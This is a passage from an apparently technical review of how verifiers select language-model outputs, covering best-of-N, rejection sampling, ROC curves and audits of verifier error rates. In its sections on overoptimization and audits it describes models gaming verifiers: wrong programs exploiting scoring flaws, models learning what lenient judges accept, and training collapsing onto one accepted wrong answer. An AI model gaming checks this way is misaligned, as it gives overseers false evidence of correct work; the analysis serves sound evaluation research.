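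The proof compares the threshold an answer's score has to beat under each method. In rejection sampling, the threshold is fixed. In best-of-N, it is the highest score among the other N − 1 answers, so it varies from one set of draws to the next. Suppose the fixed threshold is set so that rejection sampling takes N draws on average. It then rejects a share (N − 1)/N of answers, and the best-of-N threshold rejects the same share on average. But the best-of-N threshold is sometimes lower than the fixed one and sometimes higher. On a concave curve, the lower thresholds let through at least as many extra wrong answers as the higher ones keep out, so best-of-N submits at least as many wrong answers overall.

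Rejection sampling's advantage over best-of-N is largest at moderate budgets. On the example curve, rejection sampling reaches 48% with three draws on average, while best-of-3 reaches 36%. At 16 draws, the two differ by only about 0.1 percentage points because both are close to their shared limit.

Rejection sampling has practical drawbacks that the average number of draws doesn't show. The developer controls the number of draws only through the threshold, and a threshold that takes three draws on one task may take thirty on another. The number also varies by chance. With an average of 3.1 draws, about 2% of runs need more than ten. Best-of-N uses exactly N draws and can generate them all in parallel, so it may return an answer sooner even when it uses more computation. The theorem covers only one task at a time, though Dorner and colleagues see the same pattern in their experiments on whole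 benchmarks.

### When more draws lower accuracy

On a concave curve, the accuracy of best-of-N never falls as N grows. On other curves it can fall, and a very small group of wrong answers may cause this. Suppose the test suite from earlier, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, now gives scores. Most programs that passed before still score well, but 2% of wrong programs exploit a flaw in the scoring and receive the highest scores. The curve therefore runs flat from (0, 0) to (0.02, 0) before it climbs to (0.1, 0.9).

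At p = 0.2, best-of-N succeeds 33% of the time at N = 2, 48% at N = 4 and 59% at N = 10. The success rate then falls to 56% at N = 16, 26% at N = 64 and 15% at N = 100, which is worse than submitting a single program unchecked. Only 1.6% of all programs belong to the harmful group, but 100 draws have an 80% chance of including at least one, and the verifier selects a harmful program whenever one is drawn. The ROC curve's slope at the origin is zero, so the success rate also tends to zero as N grows. This verifier's AUC is 0.89, higher than that of any of the three verifiers in the table.

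Researchers call such a decline overoptimization. Dorner and colleagues' result implies that, when every answer is either right or wrong, overoptimization can occur in best-of-N only if the ROC curve is not concave. A decline at large N is therefore evidence that some high scores are less reliable than lower ones.

The guarantee for rejection sampling also fails here. With a threshold strict enough to require 50 draws on average, rejection sampling succeeds only 15% of the time, against 33% for best-of-50. A lower threshold can avoid the problem. If rejection sampling accepts every program that the original suite would have passed, it succeeds 69% of the time with about four draws. It still accepts the harmful programs, but it no longer favors them over the many correct programs that also pass. Best-of-N has no such setting, because increasing N always gives more weight to the highest scores.

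Another remedy is to measure how often answers at each score are correct and rank answers by that rate instead of the raw score. This makes the curve concave, but it requires enough labelled answers at the top of the score range, where there are few.

### Why small budgets can't predict large ones

Dorner and colleagues prove that developers can't, in general, predict accuracy at larger budgets by measuring it at a few small ones and extending the trend. Accuracy at budgets up to some limit reveals only the part of the ROC curve to the right of the strictest threshold tried, and many different curves share that part.

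Suppose a developer has measured rejection sampling on the example task at every budget up to 3.1 draws, and has seen accuracy climb steadily from 20% to 50%. This determines the curve between (0.2, 0.8) and (1, 1). The rest could take several forms:

- If it runs straight down to the origin, accuracy stays at 50% forever.
- If it continues the upper segment in a straight line to (0, 0.75), accuracy keeps rising at the same rate and reaches 100% at 6.7 draws.
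- If the remaining 20% of wrong answers all outscore every correct one, accuracy falls to zero as soon as the threshold is any stricter.

If the curve is concave, the collapse can't happen, so accuracy at larger budgets will be at least as high as the accuracy already achieved. Even then, if accuracy is still rising at the largest budget tried, a larger budget could fail to improve it further or could eventually make it perfect.

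The corresponding theorem for best-of-N shows that a very small part of the curve can determine the limit of accuracy as N grows. Changing the curve only where f is below some value δ alters the accuracy of best-of-N by at most (1 − p)Nδ. Suppose p = 0.2 and the 0.08% of wrong answers with the highest scores are moved above every correct answer. Accuracy then changes by at most about one percentage point at any N up to 16, which few experiments could detect. But the limit drops to zero, and at N = 1,000 there is already a 47% chance that one of these wrong answers is drawn and selected.

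These theorems rule out extrapolating from a trend, but the verifier can still be measured directly. If a verifier only accepts or rejects, its precision on labelled answers gives the ceiling. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses labelled verdicts this way to predict the gain from rejection sampling. Its predictions match the gains after ten attempts better than those after three, as expected of an estimate of the ceiling.

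Direct measurement needs far more data with a scored verifier, because best-of-N usually picks from roughly the top 1/N of answers. To have 100 labelled answers in that range for N = 1,000, a developer would have to label about 100,000 answers to the same task, or find a way to sample high-scoring answers more heavily. Assuming a standard shape for the score distribution instead is risky. When Iyengar replaced the measured tails of one verifier's scores with those of a normal distribution, a forecast that had been 5 points too high became 7 points too low.

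### Limits on how far selection can depart from the generator

So far the system could select as strictly as its budget allowed. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, also limit how far the distribution of submitted answers may depart from the generator's. They call this constraint "coverage", which is not the coverage defined earlier. Each answer has a ratio, which is the probability that the system submits it divided by the probability that the generator produces it. The average of this ratio over submitted answers may not exceed a limit β. With β = 1, the system has to submit the generator's answers unfiltered. For ordinary rejection sampling, the average ratio equals the average number of draws, so on the example curve β must be at least 3.1.

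When β is smaller, their sampler meets the constraint by sometimes submitting answers that the verifier rejected. They compare its accuracy with that of an ideal sampler that obeys the same limit but knows which answers are correct. The shortfall is

shortfall = transport cost × (1 − α(t − f))

The transport cost is the ideal sampler's improvement over p, which equals the smallest share of the generator's answers that the sampler has to replace. The difference t − f, known as Youden's index, is zero for a verifier that can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The factor α depends on β, p and the share of answers that the verifier accepts.

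For the example, with t = 0.8, f = 0.2 and β = 2, the ideal sampler is correct 60% of the time. The transport cost is 0.4 and α is 0.86, so the shortfall is 19 points and the real sampler is correct 41% of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues identify three regimes as β grows. At first the shortfall increases, even though the real sampler's accuracy is rising, because the ideal sampler improves faster. In the middle regime, the ideal sampler has reached 100% and the real one is still improving, so the shortfall can shrink if the verifier accepts fewer answers than are actually correct. If it accepts more than are correct, as in the example, the shortfall continues to grow. Finally both samplers stop improving. The shortfall then equals one minus the verifier's precision, so accuracy has the same ceiling as under unrestricted rejection sampling. The analysis also shows how much accuracy a system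 loses by staying close to its generator.

A similar constraint appears in reinforcement learning, where developers often penalize a model for drifting from its starting point. Dorner and colleagues prove that, when the reward is a pass-or-fail verdict and the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best possible trained model has the same distribution of answers as rejection sampling from the original generator. Its accuracy is then the verifier's precision on that generator's answers. This holds only in the limit. With no penalty, a model that gives the same wrong but accepted answer every time earns the full reward, so training could also end with an accuracy of zero.

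## Audits: how often real verifiers err, and on what

The formulas so far take the true-accept rate t and the false-accept rate f as given. In an audit, researchers measure both rates on outputs whose correctness they know from a source more reliable than the verifier. False-accept rates in audits range from zero to more than 80%. The rates depend on the choice of outputs, the threshold and the source used to judge correctness, so they are hard to interpret without knowing all three.

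### Published rates by type of verifier

In their review, Gupta and Joshi find that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while model-based verifiers tend to err by accepting wrong ones. They cite error rates from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A language model used as the verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi do not report which model generated the answers or how correctness was determined.

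AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, is an exception to the pattern, with a false-accept rate of 2.0% and a false-reject rate of 39.2%. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) measured these rates on about 1,494 problems with correct answers from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, after changing numbers in half of the answers to make them wrong. The model accepted about 15 of the 747 wrong answers, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 1% to 3% for the false-accept rate. Both rates also depend on the threshold used to turn the model's scores into verdicts, since a lower threshold would reduce false rejects but increase false accepts.

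The table adds two more reward models from the same work, a pool of model judges and two sets of unit tests.

| Verifier | Outputs tested | Source of truth | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker (Cai and colleagues) | MATH-500 answers | Not given in the review | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model (Cai and colleagues) | MATH-500 answers | Not given in the review | 33.6% | 16.2% |
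| Eight model judges, one picked at random per call (Iyengar) | MATH-500 answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Labels in a public data release | 50.7% | 6.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM (El Mansouri and colleagues) | GSM8K answers | Dataset answers, half of them altered | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM (El Mansouri and colleagues) | GSM8K answers | Dataset answers, half of them altered | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (El Mansouri and colleagues) | Programs for APPS coding problems | Dataset programs, half with added bugs | 53% | 23.3% |
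| Standard HumanEval tests (Stroebl and colleagues) | Programs by Llama 3.1 8B | Extended tests | 25% | 0% |
| Standard tests for MBPP, another set of short Python problems (Gupta and Joshi) | Programs by a base model | Extended tests | 15.3% | Not reported |

The two GSM8K reward models have similar false-reject rates, but AceMath-7B-RM is much more useful for selection because its t/f is about 30, compared with 3 for the other. The HumanEval tests have a false-reject rate of zero partly because Stroebl and colleagues dropped 14 tasks on which some programs failed the standard tests but passed the extended ones. Those programs would have counted as false rejects.

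Rule-based checkers do much worse outside mathematics. Huang and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, found that they accepted on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Configuration also matters. In an audit by Xin, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers written in equivalent forms. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Xin also found a rule-based checker that accepts an answer off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, so the zero false accepts on MATH-500 do not guarantee that there will be none on other problems.

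The review also cites Xu and colleagues, who examined 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. That is the share of rejections that were mistaken. The false-reject rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected, may be far lower. For example, if 86% of all answers were correct, a checker that rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and every wrong one would produce about the same share of mistaken rejections.

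Unit tests written by people tend to err by accepting wrong code, while tests written by language models can err by rejecting correct code. Gupta and Joshi report an audit by Rajan in which 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution. Rajan also searched for incorrect patches that would pass the existing tests, and found one for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-Bench Verified. The false-accept rate on ordinary wrong patches could be much lower, because few of them would happen to use the loopholes that this search found.

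Model judges have loopholes too, and some accept answers with no content. A sample of ordinary wrong answers contains few answers that exploit these loopholes, so a judge that is easy to exploit can still have a low false-accept rate in an audit. This matters most when a model trains against the judge, because the model can learn what the judge accepts.

### Errors concentrate on particular tasks and answers

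*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers that language models write for themselves. A model receives a task's instructions and environment and writes a program that should accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The 222 tasks involve calling software functions, changing the state of a simulated system or repairing code. Each task has hidden test cases that include several valid solutions, ordinary errors and deliberate attacks. Across 19 models, the verifiers accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. These rates are averages over the tasks, and an average can differ from the rate on almost every individual task.

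Most false rejects came from verifiers that rejected every solution tested on their task. For the nine models with task-level records, these verifiers produced 88% to 96% of false rejects. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6-astra, about a third of the verifiers rejected everything, and they accounted for about 94% of false rejects. If each task had the same number of valid solutions, the false-reject rate would be 100% on that third of the tasks and about 3% on the rest.

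One such verifier, for a banking task, rejected all nine valid solutions because they looked up past disputes. The task allowed this lookup, but the verifier's list of permitted operations omitted it. The model had tried to test its verifier on a solution of its own, but that solution also left out the lookup. The test failed for an unrelated reason, and the model submitted the verifier before it had accepted any solution.

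Verifiers written by models often reject every correct solution to a task. Stroebl and colleagues had left open whether this happens in practice. Verifiers that reject everything also raise the average rejection rate for invalid solutions. On tasks that involve a simulated system, verifiers written by GPT-5.6-sol accepted no attacks, but they accepted only 23% of valid solutions. Resistance to attack is therefore weak evidence of a verifier's quality unless it also accepts valid solutions.

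When vision-language models check their own answers to questions about medical images, they are more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five datasets. Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers in a new conversation, and the reference answers determined which were correct. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average, and the false-accept rate exceeded the false-reject rate in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

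Checking offers little protection here because the models often repeat their original mistakes. When a model's first answer was wrong and it answered again without seeing that answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were also 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had produced it, after adjustment for how lenient each model was and how convincing each generator's errors were. Testing a model on other models' mistakes can therefore understate how often it accepts its own. Medical images seem especially hard, since false-accept rates were 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general image questions.

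Different judges can also accept the same wrong answers. On average, the eight judges in Iyengar's data accepted about half of the wrong MATH-500 answers. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges, compared with the roughly 15% expected if the judges had erred independently, each at the average rate. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the false-accept rate slightly, from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the true-accept rate from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut the false-accept rate by a quarter, so the value of repeated judging depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes.

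Difficulty also affects false rejects. Gupta and Joshi cite Zhou and colleagues, whose verifier, working without a reference answer, rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. These false rejects further lower precision on hard problems, where correct answers are already scarce.

### How the rates depend on the generator

Two findings about HumanEval seem to conflict because they use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues find that a larger share of accepted programs is wrong when the generator is weaker. Using their data, Iyengar finds that the tests accept a larger share of wrong programs when the generator is stronger. This second share, the false-accept rate, rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early small model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with generator accuracy across 17 models is 0.97.

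The figures for Llama 3.1 8B show how both findings can hold. Out of every 1,000 programs it writes for the easy and hard tasks described earlier, 559 are correct and 441 are wrong. The tests accept 25% of the wrong ones, or about 110, so about 16% of the accepted programs are wrong. The tests accept a larger share of GPT-4o's wrong programs, 31%, but GPT-4o writes fewer of them. If more than 61% of its programs are correct, a smaller share of its accepted programs will be wrong than of Llama's.

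In Stroebl and colleagues' measurements, a single unchecked program from GPT-4o was correct more often than a program that had passed the tests from many of the weaker models. The tests accept correct programs more often than wrong ones, so GPT-4o's accepted programs are correct even more often than its unchecked ones. They must therefore be wrong less often than those weaker models' accepted programs, even though GPT-4o has the highest false-accept rate.

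GPT-4o's lead in accuracy over Vicuna-7B must be larger for its accepted programs to be wrong less often than Vicuna's, because Vicuna's false-accept rate is so low. If the tests accept nearly all correct programs, GPT-4o's odds of writing a correct program must be more than 21 times Vicuna's (0.31/0.015). If Vicuna were correct 10% of the time, for example, GPT-4o would have to be correct more than 70% of the time.

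Stroebl and colleagues also average over tasks, so a hard task on which few programs pass counts as much as an easy one. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raises the share of accepted programs that are wrong from 16% to about 28%, if the false-accept rate is the same on easy and hard tasks. This tends to widen the gap between weak and strong models, because more of the tasks are hard for weak models.

When verifiers give scores, a stronger generator's wrong answers may pass more often because the same threshold is used for every generator. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the same threshold for both generators, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19 reward models. When he instead set the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened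 for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce.

The reward models apparently gave generally higher scores to the larger model's answers, whether right or wrong. Such a shift matters when a system uses a fixed threshold or mixes candidates from two generators, but not in best-of-N with a single generator, where only relative scores count. Developers can correct a threshold with labelled answers from the new generator, but unit tests that only pass or fail a program have no threshold to reset. The count of reward models also doesn't show how large the shift was for each.

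A verifier's false-accept rate can depend heavily on the generator. The verifier that Zhou and colleagues studied accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak generator and 83% from a stronger one. An audit therefore needs repeating whenever the generator changes, including through further training.

### The choice of wrong examples

The wrong outputs in an audit can also determine which verifier looks best. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) tested four models on 400 videos, asking each model to choose between a true and a false statement about each video. Some false statements denied that an event had happened. Others kept the event but changed a detail, for example by describing some jars as fully visible at a moment when they were partly hidden. A model can reject a denial just by noticing the event, but to reject a changed detail it has to check what the video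 shows at that moment.

Each model gave its verdicts both directly and after written reasoning, giving eight verifiers to choose from. Choosing the one that did best against denials lowered accuracy against changed details by 8.9 percentage points on held-out videos. Accuracy against changed details was the better guide to practical use, because most of the errors made by the generator that Weng and Huang examined were of that kind.

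A more controlled experiment used tasks such as tracking an object hidden under shuffled cups. In the six combinations of model and task that met Weng and Huang's criteria, the models scored the true sequence above a false one 85% to 96% of the time when the false sequence started from a wrong state, such as under a visibly wrong cup. When the false sequence began and ended correctly and differed only in the middle, they did so 46% to 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the models had been checking little besides the start of the sequence.

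AceMath-7B-RM's false-accept rate of 2.0% could be higher on mistakes that a generator makes itself. El Mansouri and colleagues made the wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones. A changed number can contradict the working around it and so be easy to spot, whereas a generator's own mistake may be consistent with the rest of its working. The correct answers came from the dataset, so the 39.2% false-reject rate may not apply to correct answers that a generator writes in its own style.

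### Faults in the reference labels

The sources of truth that audits treat as correct also contain errors. Yin and colleagues screened the verifiers that came with their tasks and discarded 45 of 267 tasks because of faults. Gupta and Joshi cite Zhu and Kang, who collected a model's supposedly wrong answers and found that 16.4% were correct. The review also reports a closer look at the MBPP programs that passed the standard tests but failed the extended ones. Only about half were wrong, which would reduce the 15.3% false-accept rate in the table to roughly 8%.

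A few faulty labels can badly distort a verifier's measured error rate when one class of outputs is small. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct programs (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1), and the reference wrongly marks 3% of correct programs as wrong. If a strong generator writes 900 correct programs and 100 wrong ones, the reference marks 127 as wrong, of which 27 are correct. The verifier accepts 10 of the truly wrong programs and about 24 of the mislabelled ones, so its measured false-accept rate is 27% instead of 10%. If a weak generator writes 100 correct programs and 900 wrong ones, the same labelling error leaves the measured rate at about 10%.

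Faulty labels can therefore make false accepts appear to rise with the strength of the generator, even if the verifier treats strong and weak generators alike. To partly guard against this on MBPP, Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 tasks on which every program that passed the standard tests failed the extended ones, mainly because of a bug in how the extended tests compared large numbers. Iyengar lists 399 MBPP tasks, the number before any such exclusions, so faulty labels may explain some of the rise he finds there.

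The opposite fault, marking wrong programs as correct, inflates the measured false-reject rate. If the reference makes this mistake on 3% of the weak generator's 900 wrong programs, 27 of them count as correct. The verifier rejects about 24 of these and 10 of the 100 truly correct programs, so its false-reject rate appears to be 27% instead of 10%. The rate barely changes for the strong generator.

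These examples assume that the reference and the verifier err independently. When they share a mistake, the audit records agreement, and the measured error rates can be too low. Yin and colleagues discarded 35 tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. A verifier that read the results the same way would accept the same faulty solutions, and an audit against that program's labels would count them all as correct acceptances.

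## Experiments that select among recorded outputs

Researchers can test a selection rule without running the generator again. They store many outputs for each task, together with the verifier's verdicts or scores and labels that show which outputs are correct. Then they draw stored outputs at random, apply the rule and count how often it submits a correct one. This takes little computation, and researchers can test every rule on the same outputs. Iyengar ran all his experiments on a laptop processor, using outputs that other researchers had published.

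### How many attempts to make when false accepts do harm

Stroebl and colleagues again used the standard tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine correctness. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP.

On HumanEval, they measured how many attempts a system should make when submitting a buggy program is penalized. They shuffled the 200 programs for each task, checked them in order and submitted the first one that passed, giving up after K attempts. A correct submission received a reward of 1, a wrong one received a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and submitting nothing received 0. They repeated this with 1,000 shuffles and averaged the reward for each K up to 200.

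At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared, and at high enough penalties it was zero. The experiment did not penalize computation, so only false accepts limited the best number of attempts. The cause is the changing mix of tasks explained earlier, which is pronounced here because the models solved most HumanEval tasks either almost always or almost never.

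The models differed a good deal at low penalties. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models it rose slowly, which made many more attempts worthwhile. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. For GPT-4o the reward curves were almost flat, so extra attempts gained very little.

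The penalty may leave out part of the harm. In a separate test, Stroebl and colleagues told the models to follow rules on naming, comments and line length. For every model and every rule, incorrect programs that passed the standard tests broke the rule more often than correct programs did.

The experiment used old models and short tasks, which limits how far its numbers apply to current models. The newest models date from 2024, and the set includes much weaker ones such as Vicuna-7B and CodeGen. Current models solve far more of these tasks at the first attempt, so finding the best number of attempts for them requires harder tasks with their own tests.

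The verifier also had no false rejects, partly because Stroebl and colleagues removed some tasks. They report that keeping these tasks would not have changed the results much, but tests written by a language model could reject many more correct programs.

False rejects would raise the best number of attempts and lower the average reward. In the model of easy and hard tasks described earlier, with the rates for Llama 3.1 8B and a penalty of 1, the best number of attempts is two and the average reward is 0.47 if there are no false rejects. If the tests reject 20% of correct programs, the best number rises to three and the reward falls to 0.42. If they reject half, the best number is five and the reward is 0.29. The best number rises because false rejects leave more easy tasks without an accepted program after each attempt, which makes further attempts more worthwhile.

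### How closely the ROC formulas predicted accuracy

Dorner and colleagues compared their formulas with simulated selection on a few GSM8K questions. For each question they generated 1,000 answers and prompted a Qwen3 or Llama model to score each answer from 0 to 10. In some cases they averaged five scores per answer to get a finer scale. They estimated the verifier's ROC curve from these scores and used it to calculate the expected accuracy of rejection sampling and best-of-N. They then simulated both methods by drawing from the 1,000 answers.

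The predictions were close. In one comparison with a noticeable relative error, the absolute error was still below one percentage point. On another question, several verifiers gave nearly the same best-of-N accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged, which is consistent with the theory.

However, this agreement was almost guaranteed, because the curve and the simulated results came from the same answers. In the simulation, rejection sampling's success rate equals the share of accepted answers in the store that are correct. The formula computes that share from the store's values of p, t and f. The comparison therefore confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show how well a curve estimated from one set of answers predicts accuracy on another.

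That harder test would produce larger errors at strict thresholds. If 20 of the 1,000 answers clear the threshold and half of them are correct, the estimated precision has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Dorner and colleagues also used the first GSM8K questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered incorrectly, so the results provide little evidence about questions that are easy for the generator.

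They checked only whether the general patterns held on MATH-500 and the whole of GSM8K, without making numerical predictions. They used Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. They stopped rejection sampling after 25 answers to a question and counted the question as wrong if the verifier had accepted none of them.

The patterns held. On both benchmarks, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-N for the same average number of answers, and the gap closed at larger budgets. On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed equally well at small budgets but clearly differed at larger ones, so a developer who had tested only small budgets would have had no reason to prefer either verifier.

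Rejection sampling's advantage across a whole benchmark may have a second cause. With one threshold for all questions, rejection sampling draws more answers on questions where high scores are rare, while best-of-N draws the same number for every question. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the advantage that the theorem establishes for a single question.

### Choosing a threshold to suit the number of attempts

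A strict threshold rejects some correct answers, and the system can make up for this only if it has more attempts to draw on. Suppose a coding agent fixes an issue 32.5% of the time. A lenient threshold accepts 95% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones, while a strict threshold accepts 70% of correct patches and 7% of wrong ones. These rates are invented. With them, the formula for pass-or-fail verifiers gives the following success rates.

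| Attempts | No verifier | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 31% | 23% |
| 2 | 33% | 46% | 39% |
| 4 | 33% | 57% | 60% |
| 16 | 33% | 60% | 82% |

Iyengar found the same order with a real agent. He used 22 stored attempts at each of 492 issues from SWE-Bench Verified, and a language model that estimated the probability that each patch was correct. He compared using no verifier with accepting patches at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

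With one attempt, using no verifier worked best. The fall from 32.5% to 25.1% reported earlier came from a threshold of 0.5, and even the best of the three thresholds caused a fall of 1.8 percentage points. A lenient threshold worked better with two attempts, and a stricter one with four or more.

Iyengar built a planner that uses a small set of labelled attempts to make such choices. It estimates how p, t and f vary between tasks, predicts each option's success rate and picks the option with the highest. He fitted it on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. He measured regret, which is how many percentage points the chosen option's success rate falls below that of the best option in hindsight.

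| Decision | Planner | Fixed rule | Another fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for software patches | 0.33 | Always 0.5: 2.62 | No verifier: 3.58 |
| Judge calls per answer, MATH-500 | 0.06 | Always one: 0.10 | Always nine: 1.69 |
| Judge calls per answer, GPQA | 0.02 | Always one: 2.58 | Always nine: 3.84 |
| Which generators to use, CodeContests | 0.62 | Strongest model: 0.94 | Most accurate for its cost: 3.74 |

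The table averages each fixed rule's results over several budgets, and each rule does well at some of them. For example, using no verifier is the right choice with one attempt but works poorly with sixteen. Some fixed rules also come close to the planner overall. On CodeContests, the planner's lead over always using the strongest model could be due to chance.

The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because an error that affects all options equally doesn't change their ranking. On CodeContests, its largest forecast error averaged 6 points, while its regret was 0.62.

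The planner does need to account for the verifier behaving differently on different tasks. The model that scored the software patches was more lenient on easy issues. A version of the planner that assumed one pair of error rates for all issues wrongly chose the strictest threshold at 16 attempts, and its regret was 2.36, almost as high as for a fixed threshold of 0.5. The regret of 0.33 is for the version that models the variation. When Iyengar used the data to choose between the two versions, regret was 0.56, which is a fairer estimate for a developer who doesn't know in advance which version suits the task.

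The planner chose only among thresholds, but submitting the patch with the highest score did better than any threshold when there were two or more attempts. At 16 attempts, it led the best fixed threshold by 4.4 percentage points. Part of this lead arises because a threshold can reject every patch, which counts as a failure, while top-score selection always submits one. If submitting a bad patch were worse than submitting none, being able to submit nothing would be an advantage of thresholds.

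A threshold also lets the system stop early and use the remaining budget elsewhere. In a simulation on CodeContests, stopping each task at the first accepted program gave about the same success as the full plan while using 5% to 25% less of the budget. Using the saved budget on unsolved tasks, and choosing the generator again after each rejection, raised success by 0.56 points on average. The gain is small because most of these tasks were never solved by any generator.

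### Asking judges more than once

As shown earlier, a majority vote among several judge calls raises the ceiling only if it raises the true-accept rate by a larger factor than it raises the false-accept rate. Iyengar tested this condition on the stored verdicts of the eight judges from his audit.

On MATH-500, going from one call to nine multiplied the true-accept rate by 1.026 and the false-accept rate by 1.052. The condition fails narrowly, because a third of the wrong answers pass at least six of the eight judges, so a vote accepts them too. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of problems but left the average ceiling almost unchanged, at about 0.72. The measured success rate changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

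On GPQA, nine calls multiplied the true-accept rate by 1.07 and the false-accept rate by 0.75. The average ceiling rose from 0.57 to 0.64, and the ceiling rose on 86% of questions. Success improved by 1.2 percentage points with 4 answers per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. The gain grows with the number of answers because a higher ceiling matters little until the system gets near it.

These gains compare one judge call with nine for the same number of answers, so they don't account for the extra calls. When Iyengar counted each judge call the same as generating an answer and fixed the total budget, always making nine calls had higher regret on GPQA than always making one, because nine calls per answer left too little of the budget for generating answers. Always making one call was also much worse than the best choice, so the best number of calls was between one and nine or changed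 with the budget.

With 64 answers per question, a developer who used the judges' average error rates to predict the improvement on GPQA would have expected 10.0 points, about twice the real improvement. Averaging hides how the judges' error rates vary with the difficulty of the question. Using each question's own verdicts from the pilot lowered the prediction to 4.6 points.

The calls went to eight different models, so the results don't show what happens when one judge answers nine times. Repeated calls to a single judge could correct its random errors but not an error it makes every time.

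A verifier that does better than another on one benchmark can do worse on a different one. Weaver is a system that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, submitting the answer that Weaver scored highest reached 86% to 93%, compared with about 81% when the judges selected the answer. On GPQA, the same method reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

### When false rejects do the damage

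In most of these experiments, false accepts do more harm than false rejects. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, compared the two by adding errors to a verifier while replaying recorded attempts. Many problems shared one budget, which averaged 16 attempts per problem. The system chose which unsolved problem to try next based on a related model's past success on each one. With a perfect verifier, this method solved up to 14 percentage points more of the hardest problems than trying each problem in turn.

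When the verifier wrongly rejected 20% of correct answers, the gain hardly changed or even grew. When it wrongly accepted 2% of wrong answers, the gain fell by about 40%, and at 5% it almost disappeared. A problem leaves the pool once an answer passes, even if that answer is wrong. At a false-accept rate of 5%, a problem that the model can't solve has a 56% chance of leaving the pool with a wrong answer within 16 attempts.

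But Bae simulated false rejects as independent of each other, so a simulated verifier that rejects one correct answer will probably accept the next. The audits showed that real verifiers may instead reject every correct answer to a task.

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, report a case of this kind. The task is to turn a word problem, such as planning production with limited machine hours, into equations that a solver can optimize. These equations are called a formulation here, because "model" could be confused with a language model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight formulations per problem. The usual way to choose among them is a majority vote on the optimal value.

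The verifier was their version of a tester by Lian and colleagues. It changes a number in the problem, such as a capacity, to an extreme value and solves the problem again. If the optimal value moves by less than 5%, the tester rejects the formulation, because so small a change suggests a missing constraint. A correct formulation can also fail this test, because a different constraint may determine the optimal value.

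On 644 problems from the MAMO EasyLP benchmark, a plain majority vote was right 43.6% of the time. Filtering with the tester before the vote lowered this to 29.8%. The filter turned 99 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only 10. Picking one of the eight formulations at random would have scored 32.1%.

Li and Hai attribute the loss to the tester's false rejects, which they call false positives. The tester wrongly flagged 54.9% of 326 correct formulations as faulty, but these came from another benchmark, NL4OPT, where the filter lowered accuracy less, from 39.3% to 37.7%.

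In Li and Hai's counts for real candidates, Qwen wrote 5,769 usable formulations across four benchmarks. Of these formulations, 1,965 gave the correct optimal value, and the tester rejected 3,508. Li and Hai also compare the burden of reviewing these rejections with the harm from missed errors, and that comparison implies that about 1,350 of the rejected formulations were correct. The table compares the tester with two other verifiers that they applied to the same candidates.

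| Verifier | Correct formulations rejected | Wrong formulations accepted | t/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value tester | 69% | 43% | 0.7 |
| Tests derived from optimization theory | 16% | 80% | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash as judge | 36% | 3.5% | 18 |

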